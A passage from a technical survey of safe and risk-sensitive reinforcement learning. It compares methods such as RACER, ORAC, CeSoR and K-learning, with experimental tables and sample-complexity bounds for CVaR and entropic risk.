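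Stachowicz and Levine used RACER to train a real one-tenth-scale car on an outdoor figure-eight course, and compared it with FastRLAP, an earlier system that uses ordinary SAC. During training, RACER failed twice and FastRLAP four times. At speeds above 2 metres per second, where a crash can damage the car, RACER had no failures and FastRLAP had two. RACER's final speed was 3.32 metres per second, compared with 2.92 for FastRLAP. With so few crashes, the difference in failures could be luck, so the simulated results are stronger evidence.

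The table gives averages over five simulated runs of 250,000 steps. In the two driving tasks, a failure is a rollover. In the third task, a two-legged running robot called Cheetah fails if it does not stay upright. The safety critic baseline estimates each action's probability of failure and rejects the action if that probability is too high.

| Agent | Flat ground: failures, speed | Bumpy ground: failures, speed | Cheetah: failures, speed |
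|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 287, 5.9 | 363, 4.2 | 152, 7.7 |
| SAC with a limit on failures | 273, 5.9 | 315, 4.2 | 80, 7.5 |
| Safety critic | 245, 5.9 | 265, 4.0 | 63, 5.1 |
| WCSAC | 253, 2.3 | 445, 3.9 | 14, 0.0 |
| RACER | 69, 6.8 | 100, 4.6 | 11, 9.6 |
| RACER without epistemic uncertainty | 122, 6.1 | 165, 4.6 | 23, 9.5 |
| RACER without action limits | 108, 6.9 | 152, 4.7 | 26, 9.4 |

RACER failed far less often than the baselines during training, and its final policies were at least as fast. Without its treatment of epistemic uncertainty, RACER had 77% more failures on flat ground. WCSAC's training was unstable in these tests, and its low failure count in the Cheetah task is weak evidence of safety because the robot hardly moved.

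Moderate caution did not slow the agent here. Stachowicz and Levine suspect that an agent that crashes less wastes less of its network's capacity on representing crashes. Maximising the average over the worst 10% of outcomes gave a faster policy than maximising the ordinary average, but speed dropped sharply at 5% or below.

The method requires the designer to know in advance that some actions, such as driving slowly, are safe. That is plausible for a car, but a drone in flight can't make itself safe by slowing its rotors. The method also reduces failures without eliminating them, and 69 rollovers would be far too many for a full-size car. Finally, the CVaR is always computed over future return, so the agent can reverse its own plans, as in the earlier accident example.

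### Optimism as a cure for excessive caution

A cautious agent may stop exploring before it has found a policy that is both safe and useful. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) shows this in a maze with two routes to a goal. The short route crosses a square that costs 20 when a guard is present and 2 otherwise. The long route always costs 4. The agent must keep the average cost of the worst 5% of episodes at or below 5.

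If the guard is present 15% of the time, the short route has an average cost of 4.7, so an agent that limits only the expected cost takes it. But the worst 5% of episodes on that route all have a cost of 20, so a risk-averse agent should take the long route. WCSAC found the long route in only six of ten training runs, and in only three of ten when the guard was present 10% of the time. In the other runs it settled on a policy that took neither route. McCarthy and colleagues attribute this to the agent overestimating the cost of the long route and then not exploring that route enough to correct the estimate.

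Their remedy, Optimistic Risk-averse Actor-Critic or ORAC, keeps the WCSAC learning rule but collects data with a separate exploration policy. It uses two reward critics and several cost critics. When choosing an exploratory action, the agent

1. raises the average reward estimate in proportion to the disagreement between the reward critics;
2. lowers each quantile of the cost distribution in proportion to the disagreement between the cost critics, and computes the CVaR from these lowered quantiles;
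3. reduces the safety weight if this optimistic CVaR is below the limit, and increases it if it is above;
4. shifts the actor's usual action a limited distance towards a higher value of the optimistic reward minus the weighted optimistic cost.

The permitted shift shrinks to zero over training. The actor's learning rule never uses the optimism, so the final policy is still trained to keep the ordinary CVaR estimate within the limit. The general theory of optimistic exploration applies optimism to reward, and ORAC also applies it to harm.

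ORAC and RACER therefore respond to disagreement among their critics in opposite ways. Suppose the cost limit is 5 and the critics' estimates of the worst-case costs average 8, with a standard deviation of 4. Subtracting one standard deviation gives 4, which is below the limit, so ORAC treats the action as acceptable and reduces the weight on its cost. In RACER, the same disagreement would make the action look worse. ORAC's agent is more likely to discover that an apparently dangerous route is safe, but also more likely to have an accident on a route that is dangerous.

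In the maze, ORAC found the long route in all ten runs with the 15% guard and in 80% of runs with the 10% guard. It also needed fewer steps, 230,000 compared with 308,000 in the first case. The agents had got stuck in a corner in early experiments, so McCarthy and colleagues added a small reward there to encourage exploration of the long route.

The gains were smaller elsewhere. In two navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, the cost limit was 10.

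| Task and constrained share of episodes | WCSAC: return, tail cost | ORAC: return, tail cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal, worst half | 33.8, 8.7 | 34.2, 8.9 |
| Reach a goal, worst quarter | 32.1, 10.6 | 32.8, 10.0 |
| Press buttons, worst half | 14.2, 11.9 | 13.9, 9.6 |
| Press buttons, worst quarter | 10.1, 11.4 | 11.2, 12.7 |

Most of these differences are smaller than the variation between training runs. ORAC did better in CityLearn, a simulation in which an agent controls a building's temperature and electricity use through random power cuts. Its return was −1,299, against −1,418 for WCSAC, and both kept the average cost of the worst 5% of episodes at about 700, below the limit of 720. SAC-Lagrangian's return was −606, but its average cost in the worst 5% of episodes was 861, above the limit.

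Optimism may not be the main reason that such agents succeed. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, adapted ORAC and removed its parts one at a time. In two simulated running tasks with a speed limit, the agent still brought the worst tenth of episodes within the cost limit when optimism was removed, and also when a critic for average cost replaced the CVaR critic. Ordinary agents with a stricter limit on average cost also brought the worst tenth within the limit.

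Navigation among many hazards was much harder. Tetteh and Fleming tried four kinds of tighter constraint, including a limit on CVaR with a separate estimate for every state and action. As they enforced the constraints more strongly, the return fell to almost nothing, yet the cost in the worst tenth of episodes was still above 130, against a limit of 25. They think that controlling the tail works only if safe episodes with a good return are common enough for the agent to learn from. These results don't contradict ORAC's in the same family of tasks, because McCarthy and colleagues used shorter episodes and averaged over the worst half or quarter instead of the worst tenth.

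### Spreading actions in proportion to uncertainty

RACER and ORAC change how the agent rates an action. Bakopoulos and Chalkiadakis (2026), in *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty-Driven Adaptive Exploration*, change how closely it follows its policy. Their framework, ADEU, draws each action from a distribution whose centre is the action that the policy recommends and whose spread grows with the agent's uncertainty about the state:

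a ~ D( π(s), g(f(s)) ).

Here f measures uncertainty, for example by counting visits or comparing an ensemble's value estimates, and g keeps the result within a reasonable range. The agent follows its policy almost exactly in familiar states but tries very different actions in unfamiliar ones.

This helps when an agent must make a long sequence of correct moves to reach the point where it still has something to learn. Suppose an agent knows the first 1,500 steps of a path across thin ice. With a fixed 1% chance of a random move at each step, it would complete those steps without one about once in 3.5 million attempts. An ADEU agent reliably follows the known part of the path and starts experimenting where its knowledge ends.

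The basic rule therefore prevents needless accidents on familiar ground, but it is not cautious. It makes the agent behave most randomly where it knows least about the danger. For safety-critical tasks, Bakopoulos and Chalkiadakis propose two other rules for the spread:

spread = g( 1 / expected cost )

spread = g( uncertainty / (λ × expected cost) ).

With either rule, the agent keeps to its policy in states with a high expected cost. It can learn these costs from experience, but it then needs a safe initial policy. Without one, an agent whose cost estimates start near zero would explore freely in places it had never visited.

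They tested the rules on a 1,500 by 1,500 grid with holes that end the episode and other unsafe squares that count as violations. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Exploration rule | Mean reward | Violations per episode |
|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | 210 | 0.34 |
| Bonus for novel states | 267 | 0.55 |
| Optimistic ensemble | 12,605 | 0.10 |
| ADEU, uncertainty only | 59,865 | 0.01 |
| ADEU, expected cost only | 7 | 0.00 |
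| ADEU, uncertainty and expected cost | 19,255 | 0.00 |

The combined rule avoided violations but lost about two thirds of the reward. The agent that considered only cost was just as safe but learned almost nothing, because it explored at random wherever its cost estimates indicated no danger. The comparison with the other methods is unfair because all three ADEU agents had learned beforehand a safe policy for the squares next to the unsafe ones, which partly explains their low violation counts.

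Bakopoulos and Chalkiadakis also tested the basic rule on six simulated robot tasks, with 15 runs each. In every task, the best ADEU version earned more reward than an agent that explored with ordinary random noise. For a hopping robot, the rewards were 733 and 376. The choice of uncertainty measure mattered a great deal, and an ADEU agent that used ensemble disagreement earned only 293 in the same task. The results cover only rewards, although many of the tasks end an episode when the robot enters an unsafe state, and these endings could have been counted.

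### Harm during training and harm by the final policy

*SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the difference between a safe final policy and safe learning. During training, the agent uses a sequence of policies, π₁, π₂ and so on, and the resulting harm is proportional to the sum of their expected costs. Safe exploration has to keep this sum low, whereas ordinary constrained learning limits only the cost of the last policy.

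By this standard, the experiments differ widely in what they measured.

| Method | Effect of epistemic uncertainty | Harm during training | Harm by the final policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| UA-DQN | Attracts the agent | Cumulative falls | Not reported separately |
| WCSAC | None | Cost curves without totals | Average and tail cost |
| RACER | Repels the agent | Total failures | Not reported separately |
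| ORAC | Attracts the agent | Not reported | Average and tail cost |
| ADEU | Makes actions more varied | Violations in the grid only | Not reported separately |

McCarthy and colleagues report costs only from tests of the learned policy, some at intervals during training and the rest afterwards, so their results omit the costs of ORAC's exploratory actions, which are its riskiest. They acknowledge that ORAC does not guarantee safe exploration. Tetteh and Fleming measured only final policies. Bakopoulos and Chalkiadakis report ADEU's rewards from test episodes without exploration but do not specify whether its violation counts come from the same episodes, so it is unclear whether those counts include violations during exploration.

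RACER has the best evidence for safer training, because Stachowicz and Levine counted every failure and compared several baselines. But they don't show how often the finished policy crashes. WCSAC has the most detailed evidence about its final policy, though it did not perform as well in RACER's driving tests. None of these papers compares all five methods on the same task and measures harm both during and after training, so the methods' relative safety is unknown.

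Even a final policy that meets a limit on average cost can be dangerous. Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard safe-learning algorithms on three navigation tasks with an average cost limit of 25. In the worst tenth of episodes, the average cost was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. CPO met the limit in one task, with an average cost of 19, but it averaged 139 in its worst tenth of episodes.

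Mani and colleagues directly target the harm during training by making each change to the policy more pessimistic. Their algorithm, SHAPO, finds a slightly worse policy close to the current one, computes a change that would improve the worse policy, and applies that change to the current one. A rare unsafe action tends to have a higher probability in the worse policy, so it has more influence on the change. They interpret this as caution about the actor's uncertain parameters, whereas RACER's caution comes from its critics. In simulated tasks, SHAPO reduced both the total number of failures and the frequency of episodes with very high cost.

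### Learning on a physical race car

Two algorithms from 2026 combine caution and curiosity on a real robot, and the experiments with both measured costs during training. In each experiment, a remote-controlled race car had to reach a goal behind tyres without hitting them, while a computer chose its controls 60 times per second.

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, start from a conservative policy that is already safe. Their algorithm, SOOPER, explores with a second policy and keeps track of the cost so far. Before each exploratory action, it checks whether

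cost so far + pessimistic cost of taking the action and then switching to the safe policy < limit.

If the condition fails, the safe policy takes over. For example, with a limit of 25, a cost so far of 10 and no discounting, the agent may take an action with a pessimistic future cost of 12, for a total of 22, but not one with 16, for a total of 26. The pessimistic estimate includes a penalty wherever the learned models of the car in an ensemble disagree with each other.

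During planning, the exploring policy receives a bonus for the same disagreement that makes the agent more cautious when it acts. The policy learns in simulated drives that end whenever the safe policy would have to take over, and it then receives a pessimistic estimate of what the safe policy would earn. This encourages it to find better routes that don't trigger a takeover.

Wendl and colleagues trained SOOPER's starting policy in a simulator. Over five training runs on the real car, SOOPER roughly doubled that policy's reward and kept the cost within the limit throughout. It also met the limit on all five simulated tasks, judged by the largest cost at any point in training, which is a stricter measure than the average.

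*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead draws a set of possible models of the car and accepts a policy only if its expected cost is within the limit in every model. It also replaces the curiosity bonus, whose size has to be tuned, with a minimum amount of uncertainty that the agent has to encounter in each episode. If the safe policy with the highest reward already passes through enough unfamiliar situations, the agent follows it. Otherwise, the agent has to choose a more informative safe policy.

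In three runs on the real car, the agent started from recorded drives, improved on its initial policy and stayed within the cost limit. A version that checked only the average prediction had higher costs during training. In the same comparison on two simulated balancing tasks, relying on the average model also led to violations. Like RACER's results, these findings suggest that accounting for what the agent does not know prevents harm that an estimate of chance alone would miss.

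These experiments are small, and their safety depended on the agent's prior knowledge. Vignola and colleagues point out that without it, no policy can be certified as safe. Both algorithms also limit the expected cost of an episode rather than the tail of the cost distribution, so they would still permit an occasional violent crash if the other episodes had low enough costs.

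## What risk sensitivity costs in samples, and when it saves them

An agent that limits its tail losses has to estimate that tail, and rare outcomes supply little data. Suppose it runs 1,000 episodes and wants to maximise CVaR at the 5% level. Only the 50 worst returns enter the average. If returns vary about as much within the tail as overall, the agent needs 20,000 episodes, which yield 1,000 tail returns, to estimate CVaR as precisely as it estimates the mean from 1,000 episodes. Under the same assumption, estimating CVaR at level α takes roughly 1/α times as much data as estimating the mean with equal precision.

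Estimating CVaR can take more than ten times as much data as estimating the mean. In the earlier gamble, which returns 10 with probability 0.95 and −100 otherwise, all the variation comes from the rare loss. One extra loss in 1,000 tries lowers the estimated mean by 0.11 and the estimated CVaR at the 10% level by 1.1. The error in CVaR is thus ten times as large, and estimating it as precisely as the mean takes 100 times the data.

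### Blindness to success

Many deep agents learn by policy gradients. The policy is a neural network, and after each batch of N episodes the algorithm adjusts the network so that actions from good episodes become more likely and actions from bad ones less likely. The standard version for CVaR discards everything except the worst αN episodes and gives each of these the weight

(return − q) / (αN),

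where q is the highest return among them. No weight is ever positive, so the algorithm learns directly only what to avoid.

*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg et al., 2022) shows that learning only from the lowest-return episodes can stop learning altogether, a failure called "blindness to success". In the paper's test maze, the agent earns 16 points for reaching a goal and loses one point per step, up to 32. The short route crosses a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard deducts a random number of points, averaging 32. The short route has the higher average return, but in the worst 5% of crossings the guard deducts about 76 points on average, so the long route has the better CVaR.

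The standard algorithm took the long route in up to half of the episodes in a batch. None of those episodes was among the worst 5%, so the algorithm never learned from them. In most batches, every episode it kept reached neither the guard nor the goal and returned exactly −32. In those batches q was also −32, so all the weights were zero and the policy did not change.

Luck rarely ends this deadlock. Suppose a fraction p of the policy's episodes share the lowest possible return, and p is greater than α. Greenberg and colleagues prove that the chance of escaping within n updates is at most

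n × exp(−2N(p − α)²).

With 400 episodes per batch, α = 0.05 and p = 0.25, the bound is less than one in ten million even after a million updates. Larger batches lower it further because a success is less likely to fall into the worst 5% by chance.

Their remedy, CeSoR, starts with α at 1, so the agent learns from whole batches, and steadily lowers it to 5% over the first 80% of training. With this change alone, the agent learned the short route, because an agent that averages over all episodes prefers it. CeSoR therefore also learns which conditions produce the lowest returns, such as a guard on duty or a high toll, and samples them more often. It weights each episode to correct for this, and draws a fifth of the episodes from the original conditions in case the dangerous ones change as the policy improves. When the agent trained on the harder conditions but α was not lowered gradually,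 it still failed to learn from its successful episodes. With both changes, it learned the long route.

The sampling also makes up for some of the lost data. If every episode came from the worst fraction α of outcomes, the variance of the gradient would fall to at most α times its original value, which would cancel the 1/α loss. Real samplers reduce the variance less, because they control only some of the randomness.

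In a driving game, the agent had to follow an erratic car that braked hard in about 4% of episodes. With α at 1%, CeSoR's CVaR cost was 28% lower than the baselines'. The standard CVaR algorithm did worse on CVaR than an agent that ignored risk. In a server-rental task, the standard algorithm paid for eight servers at all times, while CeSoR kept five and added more when demand peaked.

CeSoR suits simulators better than physical robots. It needs control over the training conditions so that it can deliberately stage dangerous ones, and the agent isn't cautious at all at the start of training. On a real road, the staged dangers and the initial lack of caution would both add to the harm during learning.

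### Regret under entropic risk

Regret is the learner's total shortfall against the best policy over all episodes of learning, with every policy judged by the chosen objective. In 2020 Fei, Yang and colleagues published the first regret bounds for entropic risk in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, which has the same title as the earlier paper on transforming TD errors.

They consider episodes of H steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, S states and A actions. Over K episodes the agent takes T = KH steps. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret of their version of Q-learning is at most

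λ(|β|H²) × √(H⁴SAT), where λ(u) = (e^(3u) − 1)/u.

A companion algorithm, which stores its past data, has H³S² in its bound in place of H⁴S. Neither bound depends on the sign of β, which determines whether the agent is cautious or risk-seeking.

Regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes, T, so the average regret per episode falls as training continues, and halving it takes four times as many episodes. A factor of λ in the regret bound therefore multiplies the number of episodes needed to guarantee a given average by λ².

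| u | λ(u) | Episodes for the same guarantee, compared with u near 0 |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 19 | 40 |
| 2 | 201 | 4,500 |

In ten-step episodes, u = 2 corresponds to β = −0.02. At that β, an even chance of a return of 0 or 10 is worth 4.75, compared with its average of 5. Such slight caution seems unlikely to require thousands of times more data, and later proofs removed most of this factor.

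Both algorithms explore optimistically. They add a bonus to the estimated value of each action, which shrinks as the agent tries the action more and is proportional to (e^(|β|H) − 1)/|β|. In ten-step episodes, this factor is 10 when β is near zero and 295 when β is −0.5. A more risk-averse objective therefore pushes the agent more strongly towards actions it has rarely tried. ORAC also combines a cautious objective with incautious exploration.

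### What it takes to compare two rare failures

Part of the exponential cost is unavoidable. Fei and colleagues prove that, if K and H are large enough, every algorithm has tasks on which its expected regret is at least about

(e^(|β|H/2) − 1)/|β| × √(T log T).

This isn't a matter of units, because entropic values lie between 0 and H, just like ordinary returns.

A small example shows why risk sensitivity can take more samples. Suppose β is −1 and the agent has to choose between two options that normally return 10. Option A returns 0 about once in 22,000 tries, and option B about twice. Their average returns differ by less than 0.0005. But entropic risk weights a return of 0 about 22,000 times as heavily as a return of 10, since e^10 is about 22,000. A single failure therefore counts as much as all the successes together, which gives A a value of 9.3 and B a value of 8.9. The agent has to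 see several failures to learn that A fails less often, and that takes tens of thousands of episodes. The number of episodes grows exponentially here, but the number of failures doesn't, because a handful per option is enough however rare they are.

Essakine and Vernade (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification*, build their lower bound from tasks of this type. The agent waits for as long as it likes, walks down a branching path and chooses an action at the end. It then enters either a good state that pays 1 at every remaining step or a bad state that pays nothing. Only one combination of moment, branch and action, out of roughly S × A × H, has a slightly better chance of success. For cautious agents, failure is about as rare as e^(−|β|H), and for risk-seeking agents, success is. To find a policy within a small distance ε of the best, an agent then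 needs a number of episodes proportional to

SAH × e^(|β|G) / (βε)²,

where G is the largest return that one episode can bring.

Using G instead of H matters for long tasks with few rewards. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps but gives a single reward of 1 at the end, G is 1, and at β = −1 the exponential factor is 2.7 instead of e^1000. The number of samples needed therefore depends on how far apart the best and worst returns can be, not on episode length itself.

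Later work removed two parts of the original exponential factor. According to Essakine and Vernade, a 2021 analysis replaced H² in the exponent with H. Its proof kept the exponentials throughout, whereas earlier proofs converted them back to ordinary values at each step, which let errors compound over the episode. The factor in the regret bound became (e^(|β|H) − 1)/(|β|H), which is 1 without risk aversion and only 1.1 in the ten-step example with β = −0.02. However, the number of episodes implied by this bound still grows with e^(2|β|H), the square of the unavoidable factor. For small ε and ignoring logarithms, the number needed by Essakine and Vernade's own algorithm grows only with e^(|β|G). When |β|H and |β|G are both 10, the exponential factor drops from about 485 million to 22,000.

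Discounted tasks have similar bounds. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) studies the nested version of entropic risk, which applies the measure at every step. The agent has a generative model, a simulator that samples the next state for any state and action the agent chooses. In these bounds, the largest possible discounted return, 1/(1 − γ), replaces H. The paper's method estimates all the transition probabilities and then plans with them. The number of samples it needs grows with e^(2|β|/(1−γ)), and no method can reduce this factor below e^(|β|/(1−γ)) in the worst case.

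*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) proved, through a finer analysis of the same method, that the smaller exponent is enough, leaving only a gap that grows as a power of 1/(1 − γ). *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) proved that learning from a fixed dataset also requires exponentially many samples.

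Together, these results show that the high sample requirement comes from the objective, not from the difficulty of exploring. An agent with a simulator can inspect any state, and one with a dataset doesn't explore at all, yet both need exponentially many samples in the worst case. Tasks without rare, decisive outcomes can require far fewer samples.

### The price of CVaR

Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, scale the return of each episode to lie between 0 and 1. They prove that for α below one half, every algorithm has tasks on which its expected regret is at least proportional to

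√(SAK/α).

The proof compares two options that pay either 1 or nothing. Suppose α is 0.05, and the options succeed in 95% and 96% of tries. The worst 5% of outcomes are all failures under the first option, for a CVaR of 0. Under the second, four fifths of them are failures, for a CVaR of 0.2. A difference of 0.01 in the success rate therefore changes CVaR by 0.2. In general, to detect a difference of Δ in CVaR, the agent has to detect a difference of only αΔ in the success rate, which takes on the order of 1/(αΔ²) tries. Detecting a difference of Δ in the average takes about 1/Δ². CVaR thus takes about 1/α times as many tries, the same ratio as in the estimate from 1,000 episodes. The ratio was larger for the gamble because its mean was unusually easy to estimate, whereas this bound concerns the hardest tasks.

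Wang and colleagues also give an algorithm, CVaR-UCBVI, that tracks the running total of rewards. Its regret matches the lower bound, up to logarithmic factors, if the returns of all policies are spread smoothly over their range. Without that assumption, they could prove only a regret bound of √(SAK)/α. At α = 0.05, this bound is 20 times the one for an ordinary agent, compared with 4.5 times under the assumption. The assumption excludes many realistic tasks, including any in which every accident carries the same penalty.

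Chen (2026), in *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI*, removed the assumption from the main term without changing the algorithm. The argument uses the form of CVaR given earlier, in which the agent chooses a target b to maximise b minus 1/α times the expected shortfall. A target of zero gives a value of zero, because rewards are never negative and so no return can fall short of it. The chosen target must therefore give a value of at least zero, so its expected shortfall is at most αb, which is at most α because b is at most 1. The shortfall lies between 0 and 1, so its variance is no larger than its mean and is also at most α. Errors in the agent's estimates loosen this bound slightly, which adds smaller terms to the regret that still grow as 1/α.

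Those smaller terms can matter for many episodes. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the main term dominates only after about six billion episodes in a task with ten states, four actions, ten steps and α = 0.05. This is a limit of the proof, and the algorithm may do much better.

Low CVaR regret, which Wang and colleagues write "guarantees safe exploration", does so only in the long run. In the same ten-state task, √(SAK/α) is 894 after 1,000 episodes, while the greatest possible regret is 1,000. The agent could therefore do almost as badly as possible in every episode and still satisfy the bound. CVaR-UCBVI is also optimistic, so it tries actions that merely might have a good CVaR.

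The number of samples needed grows exponentially with |β|G for entropic risk, where G is the gap between the best and worst returns, and with 1/α for CVaR. Both rates reflect how heavily the measure can weight a rare outcome. CVaR multiplies the probability of an outcome by at most 1/α, while entropic risk can weight the worst return e^(|β|G) times as heavily as the best. These factors are both about 20 when α = 0.05 and |β|G = 3. The exponential growth therefore becomes a problem only when |β| is large for the range of returns. If returns range from 0 to 100, β = −0.05 gives a factor of 148, while β = −0.5 gives one of about 5 × 10²¹.

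### Seeking risk where knowledge is missing

Risk seeking alone doesn't reduce the number of samples an agent needs. A risk-seeking agent values rare wins, so it has to learn how rare they are, and it faces the same exponential bounds as a risk-averse agent. It needs fewer samples when the risk-seeking formula is applied to its uncertainty about the environment instead of to the randomness of outcomes.

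K-learning, the method in *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds*, starts from an agent with a probability distribution over the tasks it might be facing. The true value of an action under the best policy, Q*(s,a), is then itself uncertain. The agent scores the action by

τ log E[exp(Q*(s,a)/τ)],

which is entropic risk with β = 1/τ, averaged over what the agent doesn't know. If its beliefs about Q* follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the score is

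μ + σ²/(2τ).

Suppose τ is 1, action A is worth exactly 5, and the agent believes that B is worth about 4, with a standard deviation of 2. B then scores 6, and a Boltzmann choice at the same temperature picks it 73% of the time. Once experience has reduced the standard deviation to 0.5, B scores 4.1 and the agent picks it 29% of the time, close to the 27% for an ordinary Boltzmann agent. The bonus disappears once the agent knows B's average result, however much single results vary.

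In tasks with many steps, the agent computes an upper limit on these scores, the K-values. Each K-value is the expected reward, plus a bonus that shrinks with the number of visits, plus the expected value of the next state, which is

τ log Σ over a of exp(K(s′,a)/τ).

This expression acts as a smooth maximum. It carries the uncertainty of distant states back to earlier ones, so the agent will take a long route to reach a state it doesn't know. The temperature falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of episodes. Ignoring logarithms, the regret is at most about √(H³SAT), which is within a factor of √H of the best possible. This bound has no exponential factor because the agent is still trying to maximize its average return. It seeks risk only to find the best policy, and the algorithm sets how much.

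The usual test of such exploration is DeepSea, a square grid in which the agent moves down one row at each step and chooses left or right. The only rewarding square is in the bottom right corner, and each move to the right gives a slightly negative reward on average. The agent reaches the corner only by going right at every step, so an agent that moves at random needs twice as many episodes for each extra row. Within 100,000 episodes, an ε-greedy agent failed on grids with more than six rows. Soft Q-learning, which resembles K-learning but has a fixed temperature and no bonus for uncertainty, failed on grids with more than 14 rows. On a grid with 50 rows, K-learning was collecting the reward consistently after 1,000 episodes, while soft Q-learning had not got halfway across by then.

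DeepSea contains no danger, however. If the unexplored corner held a hazard instead of a reward, the K-learning agent would head for it just as directly.

### Risk-seeking with neural networks

K-learning needs visit counts and a model of the task. O'Donoghue (2023), in *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization*, adapts it to neural networks. An ensemble of ten networks predicts the reward, and the variance of their predictions serves as σ². The policy learns to maximise

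expected reward + σ²/(2τ) + τ × entropy,

summed over the episode. At the same time, the algorithm adjusts τ to make this sum as small as possible. A small τ inflates the bonus for uncertainty and a large one inflates the bonus for random behaviour, so the best τ lies in between. For a single state it is σ/√(2 × entropy), and the two bonuses then add up to σ × √(2 × entropy). The extra value that the agent sees in exploring thus falls to zero as its uncertainty does, and nobody has to tune τ by hand.

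On DeepSea, an ordinary actor-critic agent couldn't solve grids deeper than about 14 rows within 100,000 episodes, and one with a bonus proportional to σ couldn't solve grids deeper than about 50. The new agent solved grids of 100 rows, and the number of episodes it needed grew with the square of the depth. On a grid of 250 rows, 99 of 100 runs reached the goal within a million episodes. On 57 Atari games, a version that also learned from stored experience matched the peak median score of a comparable agent in about 1.8 times fewer frames. The regret bound doesn't cover this agent, because the bound assumes an exact solution of the game between the policy and τ, and the agent takes small gradient steps instead.

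Caution also sped up learning for Gehring and Precup's helicopter, where each crash cut data collection short. In DeepSea, a wrong move carries almost no penalty, and the danger to learning is that the agent never explores beyond familiar states. Seeking out unfamiliar states reduces the number of samples needed when failures do little harm and rewards are hard to find.

### One actor to learn, another to explore

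Nauman and Cygan (2025), in *Decoupled Policy Actor-Critic*, use both attitudes to risk in the same agent. Many deep agents counter overestimation by training two critics and learning from the lower of their two estimates, which equals the mean minus the standard deviation. If the estimates are 10 and 6, the mean is 8 and the standard deviation is 2, so the agent learns from 6. But the critics' estimates differ most for unfamiliar actions, so this method also makes those actions look bad, and the agent explores too little.

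The DAC algorithm trains two policies. The pessimistic policy maximises the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation, and DAC uses it for learning targets and the final tests. The optimistic policy maximises the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation and collects all the data. A penalty keeps the two policies similar, so that the data still cover what the pessimistic policy does. DAC adjusts the optimism and the penalty until the policies differ by a set amount.

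In 30 simulated tasks, mostly moving a body or handling objects, DAC matched the final score of the best competing method in 60% of the steps, with about 15% more computing time than a standard agent. The separation matters because optimism helps an agent gather data but is a poor basis for its value estimates. In tests on 15 of the tasks with few updates per step, an agent that used the optimistic actor for everything reached 8% of DAC's score, and one without the penalty on differences reached 42%.

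Nauman and Cygan interpret the two actors as maximising exponential utility, the basis of entropic risk, with the critics' errors as the source of risk. This interpretation is only approximate, because for normally distributed errors entropic risk adjusts the mean by the variance, while these algorithms adjust it by the standard deviation. The pessimism also does not protect the robot during training, because the pessimistic actor never chooses the actions that collect data. By contrast, the agent of Venkatesh and colleagues collects data cautiously and learns ordinary values.

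### When only one success has to count

Risk-seeking objectives can also help a language model that learns from answers graded 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Suppose the model answers a question correctly with probability p. Ordinary training maximises p, so a small improvement counts equally on every question. Entropic risk with a positive β instead gives the objective

(1/β) log(1 + p(e^β − 1)).

At β = 5, a small increase in p counts about 12 times as much as in ordinary training when p is 0.01, and 0.4 times as much when p is 0.5. Maximizing the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, 1 − (1 − p)^k, has a similar effect. With k = 10, the weights are 9 and 0.02. Both objectives shift training towards questions the model almost never gets right, and put less pressure on it to settle on one reliable approach to the easy ones.

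Unlike K-learning, which deals with what the model doesn't know, these objectives deal with chance in the model's own sampling, so they don't avoid the shortage of data. When p is 0.01, about 90% of batches of ten attempts contain no correct answer for the model to imitate. The objectives also assign almost no penalty to failed attempts. That is reasonable for a mathematics problem, where the model can discard wrong answers. But when an agent's attempts have lasting effects, an objective that rewards one success in ten tries ignores any damage done by the other nine.

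## Avoiding harm that the agent has never experienced

The race-car algorithms of 2026 kept within their limits because they started from a safe policy or from recorded drives. A simple argument suggests that every safe learner needs a head start of this kind:

1. A risk estimate that an agent learns only from its own experience requires examples of harm.
2. Some harm cannot be undone.
3. To learn, the agent has to take actions it has never taken before.
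4. Therefore, an agent without prior knowledge cannot guarantee safety while it learns.

*Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2014) points out that an agent exploring at random has to visit a bad state before it can label it as bad. The paper's tests of Geibel and Wysotzki's method, which learns the probability of reaching an error state, show how much harm this can involve. The agent needed about 6,000 episodes to learn that probability in a pole-balancing task and about 3,000 with a simulated helicopter. In a business simulation, too few companies went bankrupt for the agent to learn it at all. Intrinsic fear has the same limitation, because it also learns from bad states the agent has already visited.

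No better risk measure can remove this problem if it is computed only from the agent's experience. Suppose an agent starts in a room with two doors. In one world, the left door leads to a reward of 1 at every later step, and the right door leads to a pit with no way out. In the other world, the doors are swapped. Until the agent opens a door, its experience is the same in both worlds, and so is any gap, CVaR or TD error it computes from that experience. If it opens the left door with probability p and otherwise the right one, it falls into the pit with probability 1 − p in the first world and p in the second, so in at least one of them the probability is at least one half.

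The agent could also stay in the room and never collect the reward, but that is safe only if the room is harmless. That assumption is itself prior knowledge, since the room might flood in a third possible environment.

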